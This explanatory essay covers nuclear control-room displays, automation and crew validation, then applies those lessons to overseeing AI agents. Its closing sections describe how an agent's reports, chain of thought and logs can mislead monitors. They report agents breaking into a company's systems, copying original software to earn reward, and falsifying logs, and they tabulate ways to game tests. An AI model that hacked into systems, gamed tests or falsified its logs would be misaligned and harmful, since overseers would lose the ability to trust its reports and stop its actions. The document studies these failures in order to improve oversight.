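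When a display combines many signals, one bad signal can distort several conclusions, so the computer should check signals before using them. Suppose four sensors read the pressure of the primary loop as 2,150, 2,155, 2,148 and 1,700 pounds per square inch. A program that simply averages them shows 2,038, which looks like the start of a real drop. A better program rejects the fourth reading because it disagrees with the others, shows the average of the other three, 2,151, and marks the fourth sensor as suspect. This check fails if a shared fault pushes all four readings the same way.

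The NRC let utilities build the display to a lower standard than the main instruments. It did not have to survive an earthquake or keep working after a single failure, because operators would still have the panels. Operators had to train for accidents both with and without it. The lower standard made the display cheaper and quicker to install. The NRC also accepted that a good display might make large changes to the control room unnecessary, which gave utilities another reason to install one. But the lower standard also gave operators less reason to learn to rely on the display, since it might be blank in an emergency.

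The rules described the users only as the control-room staff responsible for preventing core damage. That could mean the operator at the controls, the shift supervisor or the new technical adviser, who have different jobs and stand in different places.

### How the displays performed in service

In 1985 NRC staff visited six plants, chosen to represent the main types of reactor and display. Five had declared their displays operational, as the agency had ordered, but at two of these the display did not work. The NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System Malfunctions* (1986) describes serious availability problems at three of the six. Someone at one plant told the staff that the system "has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure".

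Half of the plants had displays with false data or alarms that could mislead a crew. Most of these problems came from poor upkeep. For example, engineers had changed an alarm limit in the plant, but nobody had updated it in the software. Some operators said they would not use the display under any circumstances, and the NRC thought their distrust was justified. At one plant, people outside the control room routinely changed what was on the screen without the crew's knowledge.

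Other problems came from how companies had organised the work. Several senior managers at one plant regarded the display as optional in all conditions, and the operators there did not know who should watch it. Three plants had no defined role for it in an emergency and no primary user. Six plants are a small sample, but the inspectors found the same faults repeatedly. The display at Davis-Besse had also not been working during a real emergency that June.

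*Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective by an NRC author in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that in the agency's wider review of 57 reactors, about 70 percent of the displays that utilities had declared operational missed at least one basic requirement. It adds that the audits uncovered no serious safety concerns, so the figure reflects displays that were incomplete or poorly maintained, not necessarily useless or dangerous.

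The NRC's *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (1989), better known as Generic Letter 89-06, gave utilities 90 days to certify that their displays complied, commit to a schedule for changes, or explain why they could do neither. It listed twelve reactors whose displays were already fully satisfactory and stressed that a relatively simple display could meet the requirements. *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989), a guide by NRC staff, was sent with the letter and described designs that reviewers had accepted or rejected, with reasons.

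In a progress report written after May 1990, the NRC counted about 99 percent of the applicable Three Mile Island requirements as complete across 114 licensed reactors. Its staff had settled the status of the safety display at every unit except the two at Farley. These figures count items recorded as complete, and the 1985 visits had shown that a display could be recorded as complete without working in the control room.

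### Evidence from simulators

Westinghouse's tests for EPRI are the main evidence in favour of the display. Eight crews each had one of two prototypes, and Woods recorded how often they consulted it and whether it gave them what they needed.

| Prototype | Crews | Test events | Successful consultations | Unsuccessful consultations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Panel A | 5 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Westinghouse panel | 3 | 11 | 36 | 4 |

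In one test, an operator read the wrong scale on the control board and reported that a steam generator was empty. A colleague used the Westinghouse display to find the error. In another test, a supervisor saw on the display that feedwater was still reaching a damaged steam generator that the crew thought it had shut off. Crews otherwise failed to correct these kinds of mistake. The display helped because it gave an effect signal for the whole plant.

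Woods found that the display influenced events most when the shift supervisor used it to follow the rest of the crew's work. One supervisor stood beside it for almost all of the first 18 minutes. Crews in these tests detected the first failure without difficulty but needed more help checking whether their response was working. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept*, however, describes the display as an aid for detecting problems.

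Panel A did badly because of faults that had little to do with the idea of an overview. It updated only every 30 seconds, took 10 seconds to respond to a command, and drew its trends on logarithmic scales that hid peaks and rates of change. Woods attributed some of these faults to compromises in building the prototype.

The favourable results warrant caution. Westinghouse was developing the better panel for sale. Different crews used the two panels, and one crew made 17 of the 36 successful consultations. Woods also wrote that his panel accounted for only 6 percent of unsuccessful consultations, but his table gives 4 of 19, or 21 percent. (Four is 6 percent of all 64 consultations.) Above all, the retraining schedule and the variety of the crews' strategies ruled out a statistical comparison of crews with and without a display.

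Blackman and Gilmore (1984), in *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, did make such a comparison for the NRC and found that operators performed better without the extra screen. They recruited 20 current or former operators of the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, an experimental reactor in Idaho, and randomly assigned them to five groups of four. Every operator controlled a simulated plant through a touch-sensitive panel on one screen. Four groups also had a second screen with a safety display, in the form of a star, a bar chart, a set of meters or a map of pressure against temperature. The fifth group had only the control panel.

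Each operator worked alone through six simulated accidents in random order, including a ruptured steam-generator tube and a loss of main feedwater. Two examiners who licensed operators classified every action. Operators earned 3 points for a desirable step that was part of the procedure, lost 1 for an ineffective step, and lost 3 for the worst kind of mistake. The experimenters added up the points for each accident.

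| Equipment | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control panel alone | 93.7 | 69.9 |
| With bar chart | 70.0 | 46.0 |
| With meters | 48.5 | 74.8 |
| With pressure-temperature map | 42.0 | 23.2 |
| With star | 40.0 | 27.7 |

The four groups with a display averaged 50.1, about 44 points less than the group without one, and the difference was statistically significant (t = 2.46, p < 0.05). The examiners also gave each solution an overall percentage mark, and those averages followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

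The evidence from the plant's readings was weaker. After a valve on the steam side stuck open, operators without a display kept the reactor's power closer to its target than those with one. In a different accident, one temperature was outside its limits 88 percent of the time for operators with the pressure-temperature map and 99 percent of the time for those with the other three displays. Blackman and Gilmore tested several readings in each of six accidents, so two significant results could easily have arisen by chance.

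The researchers warned against applying the result directly to power plants. Their control panel already showed all the necessary readings and controls on one logically arranged screen, unlike any real control room. It was itself a kind of safety display, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second overview. They thought the most likely cause of the poorer scores was that operators had to divide their attention between two screens, but they could not rule out unfamiliarity with the display or the nature of the task. They concluded that every safety display needed a thorough operational test.

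The two studies are compatible if the benefit depends on who looks at the display. A lone operator who is already working the controls must take attention away from the first display to look at a second. A supervisor who isn't working the controls loses much less by looking, and can catch errors that the operator cannot see. Blackman and Gilmore raised this possibility, but neither study tested it by giving the same display to an operator in some crews and to a supervisor in others.

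Plants have kept both overview displays and emergency procedures. Davis-Besse put a new safety display into service in March 2000. *Safety Parameter Display System Using PI* (2002), by the software's maker, OSIsoft, describes a system that receives data on 5,500 points every one to five seconds and offers 14 required displays and 51 supplementary ones. Its updates are clearly faster than Panel A's, which came every 30 seconds, but with 65 displays to choose from, the crew again has to know where to look. A supplier's description is also not evidence of how well crews perform with the system.

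### Following procedures mechanically

Critics of symptom-based procedures object that crews may follow the steps without understanding the plant. Such a crew could miss a sign that the procedure does not mention, or act on an instruction that does not suit the situation. It might also lose its diagnostic skill through lack of practice, and then need that skill when the procedure no longer covers what is happening.

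The 1985 emergency at Davis-Besse gives the objection some support. The shift supervisor delayed the last resort, and the feedwater came back in time. Applying the written rule at once would have shut the plant for days with no benefit. But this one fortunate result is poor evidence that judgement is safer than the rule. The supervisor did not know that the plant had met the rule's condition, and if the start-up pump had failed, his delay would have used up time that the crew needed.

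Three Mile Island doesn't fit the critics' argument well, because its operators were already following a rule mechanically. They had learned never to let the pressurizer fill, and they applied this without checking whether the core had enough water. A better rule, based on more than one reading, would have required no more insight from them. Woods's figures also weigh against relying on crews to reason their way out of a mistaken diagnosis, since none of the crews that misidentified the plant's state corrected the error without help.

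Farley's arrangement partly meets the objection by keeping diagnosis but relying on it less. The crew still tries to identify the accident, because a crew that knows which steam generator is leaking can act faster than one that responds only to falling levels. If the diagnosis is wrong, the status trees should still show that a function is failing. This works best when one person follows the recovery procedure and another checks the trees. The second person is less committed to the crew's explanation, much like the newcomers who prompted the closing of the block valve at Three Mile Island.

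Status trees do not protect against a false instrument reading. At Fukushima Unit 1, a tree based only on water level would have led the crew to conclude that the water was above the fuel that evening, when the core was probably already melting. Checking the temperature at the core exit as well would have given them a chance to notice the contradiction, if that sensor still had power. Even then, they would have had to stop and ask why the two readings disagreed, and critics fear that crews will lose this habit if they only follow the tree's arrows.

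## Digital control rooms: showing what the automation does and testing it with crews

Operators in a modern control room read most of the plant's state from computer screens, and computers do more of the work. At Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor that started its first chain reaction in December 2021, each of the three operators has eight screens and chooses what to show on them from a large set of displays. Three wall-sized screens give everyone an overview, and a backup panel has conventional controls in case the computer system fails. Leitner and Miller (2022), in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*, describe the room and how they tested it with crews.

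Most American plants are getting screens piecemeal. According to a survey cited in Mortenson and Boring's *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*, US utilities were likely to replace one system at a time during shutdowns, typically starting with systems that have no safety function. This produces a hybrid control room, with new screens among the old switches and meters. Operators get used to the new equipment before it controls anything vital, but for years they have to work with both kinds.

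### What changes when panels become screens

Every gauge on a panel stays visible in a fixed place, but a reading on a screen is visible only while somebody has called it up. If a plant has 400 display pages, an operator with eight screens sees 2 percent of them at a time.

Screens solve some old problems. With them, an operator at Three Mile Island could have checked the drain-tank gauges without leaving his post. But he would have had to think of checking them, whereas an operator might notice a gauge on a panel without looking for it.

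Operators also have to do the work of finding and arranging displays. O'Hara (1994), in *Advanced Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline*, distinguished an operator's primary tasks, such as monitoring and controlling the plant and making decisions, from secondary tasks such as setting up the workstation. If an operator has to change displays 20 times in an emergency, at six seconds each, he spends two minutes on secondary tasks, probably when time is shortest. O'Hara wrote the guideline for the NRC, whose 1981 control-room guidelines predated most of this technology.

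An on-screen control may do different things depending on its mode. If an operator types "50" into a box for a feedwater valve in manual mode, the valve opens halfway. In automatic mode, the computer may treat 50 percent as the water level to maintain and open the valve fully to reach it. Designers can reduce the risk of confusion by putting the mode beside the number, as in "valve opening 50%" or "target level 50%".

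Procedures have also moved onto screens. According to *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a computerized procedure can keep the operator's place, check that they have selected the right component, make calculations, link to on-screen controls, and enable only the steps that apply. These functions should prevent skipped steps and slips. But a program that decides which steps apply depends on the plant's sensors. If a false reading causes it to disable a necessary step, the operator may never consider that step, whereas on paper they would at least have read it.

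### Events in Chinese plants

It is hard to tell how often such faults matter, because plants seldom report confusion that an operator sorts out on the spot. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025, some of them outside the main control room. Two analysts read every report and recorded whether it involved a problem with a procedure, the interface, or both. In one event, an operator thought the symbol "O" meant an isolation valve was closed, when it meant open. In another, a newly assigned operator pressed the wrong button on a crowded panel.

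| | Procedure problem | No procedure problem | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interface problem | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| No interface problem | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Total | 46 | 13 | 59 |

From these counts, Xiao and colleagues calculated an odds ratio:

(19 / 3) / (27 / 10) ≈ 2.35.

They claim in their abstract that interface problems more than double the likelihood of departing from a procedure, but their data don't support this. Although the odds more than double, the share of events with a procedure problem rises only from 73 to 86 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24; 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.57 to 9.68). The sample also includes only events that went wrong, and not the times when operators used a poor display without trouble, so it can't show how much a poor display raises the risk.

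Other results in the study are weaker than they look. The abstract gives 42.6 percent as the share of all events that involved interface faults, but that figure covers only the less serious class. The share across all events is 37.3 percent. A machine-learning model was right in 68 percent of cases when predicting whether an event involved a procedure problem, whereas answering "yes" every time would have been right in 78 percent.

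Xiao and colleagues also ran a simulator test in which six graduate students made 518 checks of plant readings, some involving deliberately confusing names or layouts. The students made 22 errors, six of which were confusions such as mixing up similar names. The test had no matching tasks with clear names and layouts, so it cannot show how many errors the confusing ones caused.

The event descriptions are more useful than the statistics. Layout contributed to nine of the 22 interface-related events, labels to six, ambiguous indications to five, and mismatches with procedures to five. An event could have more than one cause. Reviewers had found the same kinds of fault in American control rooms in the 1970s.

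### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can take away the easy parts of an operator's job and make the rest harder. In her account, designers may see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. They must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

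Taking over from the automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He will also be taking over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

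The operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer must act on much less information.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but somebody still has to notice if they fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

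Bainbridge thought it was a more serious problem that operators cannot always check a computer's decisions as it makes them. If a company installs the computer because it can use more information than a person and make better decisions faster, the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a constant level by adding 45 gallons a minute, and can add at most 70. A leak begins and grows by 5 gallons a minute every hour. The controller adds more water, so the level stays steady for five hours. When the level starts to fall, the operator discovers a leak of 25 gallons a minute, and the controller has no spare capacity left. The level gauge was correct throughout, but a display of the flow into the tank would have shown the trend within the first hour or two.

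Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Alarms could signal unusual activity by the controls as well as unusual readings. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Bainbridge accepted that only automation could respond in time to failures that develop within seconds. The plant should not be built if that automation could not be made reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

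Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies and experience, not a new experiment, and it does not show that automation makes a plant less safe overall. Suppose a crew deals with ten disturbances a year by hand and mishandles 1 percent of them, or one every ten years. Automation then handles nine of the ten, leaving the crew with one disturbance a year and little practice. If the crew mishandles 5 percent of those, failures fall to one every 20 years. If it mishandles 20 percent, they rise to one every five. The break-even point is 10 percent, so automation can be worthwhile even if Bainbridge is right about the loss of skill. This is also why Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, since operators who rarely step in learn less from the job.

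### Displays drawn from the plant's physics

An operator facing an unforeseen fault has no procedure for it and has to reason from how the plant works. Ecological interface design tries to support that reasoning. Designers identify the physical laws that govern the equipment, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and draw the display so that an apparent violation is easy to see.

For a tank, the relevant law is

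rate of change of mass in the tank = flow in − flow out.

Suppose a tank's instruments show 50 kilograms of water entering and 50 leaving every second, while its level indicates a loss of 5 kilograms a second. Either the tank is leaking or an instrument is faulty. On an ordinary screen, the operator would have to notice three separate numbers and do the subtraction. An ecological display could show the two flows as bars joined by a line. A horizontal line would mean the level should be steady, so a falling level next to it would stand out.

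The designer needs to know only how an intact tank behaves and does not have to predict the leak. But the plant must measure every quantity in the equation. The plant at Three Mile Island measured neither the flow through the relief valve nor the total water in the loop, so this kind of display could not have shown the imbalance directly.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested the idea at Halden, Norway, on a full simulator of a boiling-water reactor (*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, 2008). Six licensed crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, came from the plant that the simulator copied. They used three sets of displays: a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs and some combined graphics, and an ecological set. The ecological displays covered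 only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

Each crew worked with all three sets. The plant's procedures covered the disturbances in three of the scenarios but not in three others. The researchers divided every scenario at the first alarm to separate noticing a problem from dealing with it. Plant experts had written the best responses beforehand, and one expert watched the operators and awarded up to three points for each response.

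The ecological displays had a marked advantage in monitoring for unanticipated events before the first alarm sounded, but made no difference in other tasks. Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help most in scenarios without a procedure. This was partly right, since the displays helped operators notice an unfamiliar problem but not solve it.

Because every operator used every set, differences in ability between operators cannot easily explain the result. The participants were working professionals, while some earlier power-plant studies had used students. But six operators are too few to rule out a moderate benefit in the other tasks. The researchers had designed the ecological displays themselves, and the expert who scored the operators could presumably see which displays they were using.

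### Showing what the automation is doing

A display can also show the automation's target, what it is doing to reach that target, how close it is to its limits and why it has blocked a command. In the example of the leaking tank, the display would show the controller adding more and more water. At Davis-Besse in 1985, a message such as "feedwater valves closed: manual low-pressure command" would have shown the crew which system had closed the valves and why.

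Human-factors engineers call automation transparent when people can see what it is doing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe point out that other engineers use the word for the opposite. A network engineer, for example, may call a system transparent if it works so smoothly that users don't notice it. They suggest "apparency" for displays that show what the automation is doing. Their example of what can happen when designers hide automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down and contributed to two fatal crashes. They say emails between the developers and the regulator show that hiding MCAS from pilots was intentional.

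The most relevant nuclear evidence comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews on a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual components, including controllers, automatic protections and interlocks (devices that block an action under certain conditions). Crews performed better with this information. In the third, the automation carried out the steps of procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but crews did not perform better with them.

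The third experiment differed from the others in at least two ways, so it doesn't show why the benefit disappeared. Automation that works through a procedure may be harder to follow than a controller that adjusts one valve, since the operator has to understand the purpose of a whole sequence. Or the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant, as Blackman and Gilmore suspected the second screen did in their experiment. Skraaning and Jamieson advised designers not to assume that the principle extends to automation that acts as an agent.

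Military research gives similarly mixed results. US defence researchers developed a model of what an automated agent should tell its supervisor, and tested it with several kinds of simulated task. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found that more information sometimes improved performance, but not always in the order the model predicted. It usually had little effect on workload, and its effects on trust and on understanding of the situation were inconsistent or small. The experimenters had also displayed different information for the same level of the model, so it was not always clear what they were testing. Skraaning and colleagues thought it was too early to accept the model as a guide to design.

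Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, argue for learning from prototypes and realistic experiments instead of relying mainly on models of "questionable predictive value". The mixed evidence favours this approach. Designers have good reason to try showing the automation's activity, but they need to test the actual display with the people who will use it.

### The case for physical controls

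*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes restoring some of the physical controls that screens replaced. Buttons, switches and knobs would move by themselves to show what an automated system has done, as the sliders on some audio mixing desks already do. A control could also resist pressure when using it would be unsafe, or rise from the panel to suggest the next action. The paper cites the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose touchscreens buried the steering and throttle controls in menus.

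A moving switch would avoid some of the problems of screens, because it stays in one place, does one job and shows its state where the operator acts on it. But a switch for a relief valve would have to follow a position signal from the valve. If it moved to "closed" because the computer had sent a command, it would repeat the fault of the light at Three Mile Island and be more convincing than the light was.

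Controls that resist or hide raise a different problem, because the automation may be wrong about what is unsafe. An operator would need a way to override it, which Goedicke and colleagues allow for in some designs. They have built early prototypes but have not yet shown that the idea improves performance. Three Mile Island also fits their case poorly, since its control room was full of physical switches. The crew struggled because of what the panels showed and where, and many of the same faults are possible with any kind of control.

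### The review process in NUREG-0711

NRC staff use a guide called NUREG-0711 to review how a company designs a control room. It grew out of the same early-1990s work as O'Hara's guideline. That work concluded that reviewers should follow a design from the start and use more than checklists, partly because new control rooms differed so much from one another. The third revision, from 2012, has twelve elements in four phases, according to Boring's summary in *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*.

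| Phase | Elements | Example: a new feedwater display |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Managing the programme; past experience; dividing work between people and machines; task analysis; staffing; important human actions | Learn from past losses of feedwater; decide whether the pumps start automatically; list what an operator must know to start them by hand |
| Design | Interface; procedures; training | Draw the display, write matching instructions and teach both |
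| Verification and validation | One element covering both | Check the display against the guidelines, then test it with crews |
| Implementation and operation | Installing the design; monitoring performance | Confirm that the plant has what the crews tested, and watch for later problems |

Verification compares the interface with a standard, such as a minimum size for letters. Validation tests whether people can do the job with the interface. A display can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, every label is legible while the two readings that an operator needs together are on different screens.

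Boring mainly criticizes the guide for requiring validation with crews once the room is finished but not requiring tests during design. Once the room is finished, correcting a fault may mean changing software, procedures and training together. He recommends showing operators still pictures of the screens when the design is about 30 percent complete and a working prototype at about 70 percent. He also finds little guidance for plants that replace one old system at a time, as most American plants do.

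Crews can test new screens before they are finished, as one did in a workshop for Duke Energy's Robinson plant. According to Mortenson and Boring, the crew first used the existing turbine controls in four simulated situations, including a turbine start-up and a leaking steam-generator tube. The next day, they talked through the same situations using unfinished pictures of the new screens. The pictures did not respond to the plant, so nobody could measure how well the crew would control the plant with the new screens. But the operators could point out missing information while it was still easy to add.

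### Crew validation at Olkiluoto 3

Crew validation tests whether the finished interface, the procedures and trained operators work together on a full simulator. At Olkiluoto 3, the plant's supplier hired outside specialists to plan and run the test. Preparation began in 2015, and the crews took part in 2019. Leitner and Miller, who worked for the two firms involved, explain the method in detail but do not report how many criteria the crews met.

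Six licensed crews took part. The team wrote four scenarios, one for normal operation, one for abnormal operation and two for emergencies, each intended to last three to six hours. Each crew ran two scenarios and three different crews ran each scenario, for a total of 12 runs. Operators did not know which scenario they would face and promised in writing not to tell colleagues about it. The team added disturbances such as smoke in the control room, failed digital controls, loss of the electronic operating manual, and telephone calls from managers.

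The team defined success before the runs. Without a definition set in advance, observers who have just watched a crew struggle can persuade themselves that the result was good enough.

| What the team assessed | How it was measured | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Observers checked four to eight key points in each scenario | No unforeseen escalation, major equipment damage or relevant delay caused by the crew; three to five further criteria for each scenario |
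| Human error | Observers compared actions with the expected sequence | No severe error left undetected and uncorrected; the team judged lesser ones |
| Situation awareness | Status reports, briefings and questions during pauses | At least one member of the crew understood the situation and could act on it |
| Communication | Observers checked specific behaviour, such as whether the listener responded | Correct and sufficient communication |
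| Coordination | Operators said what their colleagues were doing | Each knew the others' tasks |
| Workload | Operators rated their spare capacity every 20 minutes | Within a limit set beforehand |

The researchers stopped each run three times and sent the crew to another room with tablet computers. One question listed six plant readings or conditions, three of which were relevant to the next decision. An operator who knew that three were right and guessed would have a 1 in 20 chance of choosing all three, since there are 20 ways to choose three items from six.

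Situation awareness was still the hardest quality to measure. When the researchers asked operators about their "next task", one might say he would raise the power and another that he would open a particular valve. Both could be right, but their answers did not show whether they understood the situation in the same way. Pausing the simulation a few minutes earlier or later could also change the correct answer.

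The criterion for situation awareness was fairly lenient, since a crew could meet it if only one of its three operators understood the plant. That is reasonable if that operator speaks up and the others listen, so readers need to consider the results for communication and coordination as well.

Realism was a problem in one scenario. A telephone call was supposed to lead the crew to evacuate the control room and use a remote shutdown station, but crews disagreed about how dangerous the situation was. Some wanted to leave very quickly, and others did not want to leave at all. The test could not show whether they would have behaved the same way with real smoke or a real threat.

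Even so, the test covered far more than a checklist could. Before allowing the first fuel into the reactor, the Finnish regulator used the results to help decide whether the plant was ready to operate.

### What twelve successful runs can show

Suppose that all 12 runs of such a test succeed. If every run has the same chance p of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that would give such a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

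(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A perfect record over 12 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 percent. For the three runs of a single scenario, the limit is 63 percent.

To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the number of clean runs must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299. At one run a day, as at Olkiluoto, this would take 299 days of testing. If a single run failed, the total needed would rise to 473.

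The runs at Olkiluoto were not fully independent either, because each crew took part twice, and a crew that communicates well is likely to do so both times. If the second runs added nothing new, the test would have only six independent results, and the upper limit after a perfect record would be 39 percent. The actual limit lies between that figure and the one for fully independent runs.

A small test is much better at finding common faults than at proving that failures are rare. The table gives the chance that a fault will affect at least one run, depending on how many crews it would mislead.

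| Crews that the fault would mislead | 3 runs | 6 runs | 12 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 3 | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 6% | 11% |

A test with six crews would very probably reveal a label that misleads a third of operators, if the scenario required them to use it, but would probably miss a fault that misleads one crew in a hundred. Designers can improve the odds by testing earlier and more often, and by choosing scenarios that put the most demand on the parts they trust least. If they change the display after a failure, they need new runs, because the earlier successes were with a different design.

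Boring reports a criticism that one set of tests cannot represent every situation a crew may later meet. Even 299 runs without a failure would establish a low failure rate only for events like those in the test. The simulator that trained the Three Mile Island operators could not reproduce the problem they faced, so a crew validation on it would have missed that problem no matter how many crews took part.

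### Smaller crews and new reactors

Some companies want to run several small reactors from one control room, with fewer operators per reactor. American regulations, written for large plants, set the minimum number of licensed operators according to how many reactors and control rooms a site has. In October 2024, the NRC proposed a framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, that would let applicants justify their own staffing plans with human-factors analysis. In May 2025, an executive order required the agency to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026.

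There is little direct evidence on such control rooms. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator* (2023) describes a study in which two former operators worked separately through increasingly complex scenarios with three reactors. The study aimed to test whether the simulator, an educational tool, could support research on staffing and on how operators divide their attention. With only two participants, it could not establish how many reactors one operator can safely supervise.

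Licensed operators are scarce, which limits the size of any experiment, so the NRC has studied whether novices can stand in for them on common control-room tasks. It ran three large experiments with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full simulator. Novices may be adequate for testing which of two screens lets people find a reading faster, but they cannot show how an experienced crew would diagnose an unfamiliar accident, because they lack the crew's knowledge.

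A smaller crew makes some of the criteria from Olkiluoto harder to meet. An operator alone at the controls must understand the situation, since no colleague can make up for a mistake. Automation would also have to do more of the work, including procedure steps, and Skraaning and Jamieson found no benefit from displaying the automation's activity for those steps.

Computers may also advise the crew. Idaho National Laboratory has developed support systems that assess a developing fault and recommend a response, leaving the action to the operators. If the advice were always right during validation, the test would show only that crews can follow it. Some scenarios should therefore have the system misdiagnose the fault while other instruments read correctly, so that observers can see whether the crew notices in time.

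## Choosing what an overseer of AI systems sees

An AI agent acts by itself, unlike a control room's advisory systems, which leave the action to the operators. An agent is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and use websites. Given a task such as fixing faulty code, it may take hundreds of steps before reporting back. The overseer is the person assigned to watch the agent and correct or stop it if necessary. Overseers can rarely follow the steps as they happen, so, like a reactor crew, they have to rely on what the interface shows to judge the work.

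The designer has to choose what to display, because the nuclear experiments give little reason to expect that showing everything the agent does would work. Crews performed no better when separate displays showed the activity of automation that carried out procedures, and an agent's work is more like that than like a controller adjusting one valve.

### Five signals

| Signal | What it is evidence of | How it fails | Cost to read |
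|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the agent claims to have done | The claim is false or leaves out a failure | Seconds |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning that the model wrote down | The text omits what mattered, or the model did not need to write it | Hours for a person, so a second model usually reads it |
| Log of actions | Which commands the agent issued and what came back | It does not show the purpose, and it can have gaps or false entries | Hours, plus knowledge of the software |
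| Independent check | The state of the finished work | It covers only what somebody thought to test | Effort to build and machine time to run, then seconds |
| Measurements inside the model | Patterns that accompanied some behaviour in earlier examples | The same pattern may mean something else in a new situation | Access to the model, and specialists to interpret the readings |

The chain of thought is the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before or while it acts. The model writes it to solve the problem, and its use to an overseer is a by-product. The log records the agent's requests to other software and the replies. A logged request corresponds to a valve's command signal, and an independent check supplies the effect signal.

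Measurements inside the model are the least developed of the five. As a language model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. In principle, researchers can train a detector on activations from cases where they know the model gave a false answer, then use it to look for the same pattern elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is still investigating.

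The cost of reading is easy to underestimate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of those agents at work. Many ran to millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, a record of one million tokens takes

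1,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 3,000 minutes,

or 50 hours. At that length, 1,300 records would take one person 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied.

Those AI readers made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were summarising. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. A monitor built on the model it watches may share that model's faults, just as two sensors with a common power supply can fail together, so its agreement adds less assurance than it seems to.

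### An agent reports that its tests pass

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in a program that has 200 tests, each a short piece of code that checks one behaviour. The agent reports, "Fixed the bug. All 200 tests pass." The overseer can accept this, look in the log for the test run, or ask for a fresh run. In a fresh run, a separate system restores the original tests from a copy that the agent cannot change and runs them against the finished program on a clean machine.

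| What happened | Report | Log | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed the bug and ran the tests | All pass | 200 pass after the last edit | 200 pass |
| It broke something and never ran the tests | All pass | No test run | 3 fail |
| It ran the tests, then made another edit that broke something | All pass | 200 pass, followed by an edit | 3 fail |
| It rewrote three failing tests | All pass | An edit to the tests, then 200 pass | 3 fail |
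| It wrote code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers | All pass | 200 pass after an odd-looking edit | 200 pass |
| The log contains a false test result | All pass | 200 pass | 3 fail |

The report is the same in all six cases. The fresh run exposes four of the five bad cases, and no one has to read anything unless a test fails. It misses the program written to satisfy the tests, which an overseer could catch by reading the edit or by adding tests that the agent had never seen.

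The last two rows have real counterparts. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training without seeing the original, but obtained the original and copied it exactly. A check of the result alone would have found a perfect match, and the training system rewarded the copy. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 records, over 7 percent of their collection, where agents had deliberately made the log show something other than what ran. These were all small trials and easy to spot, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones.

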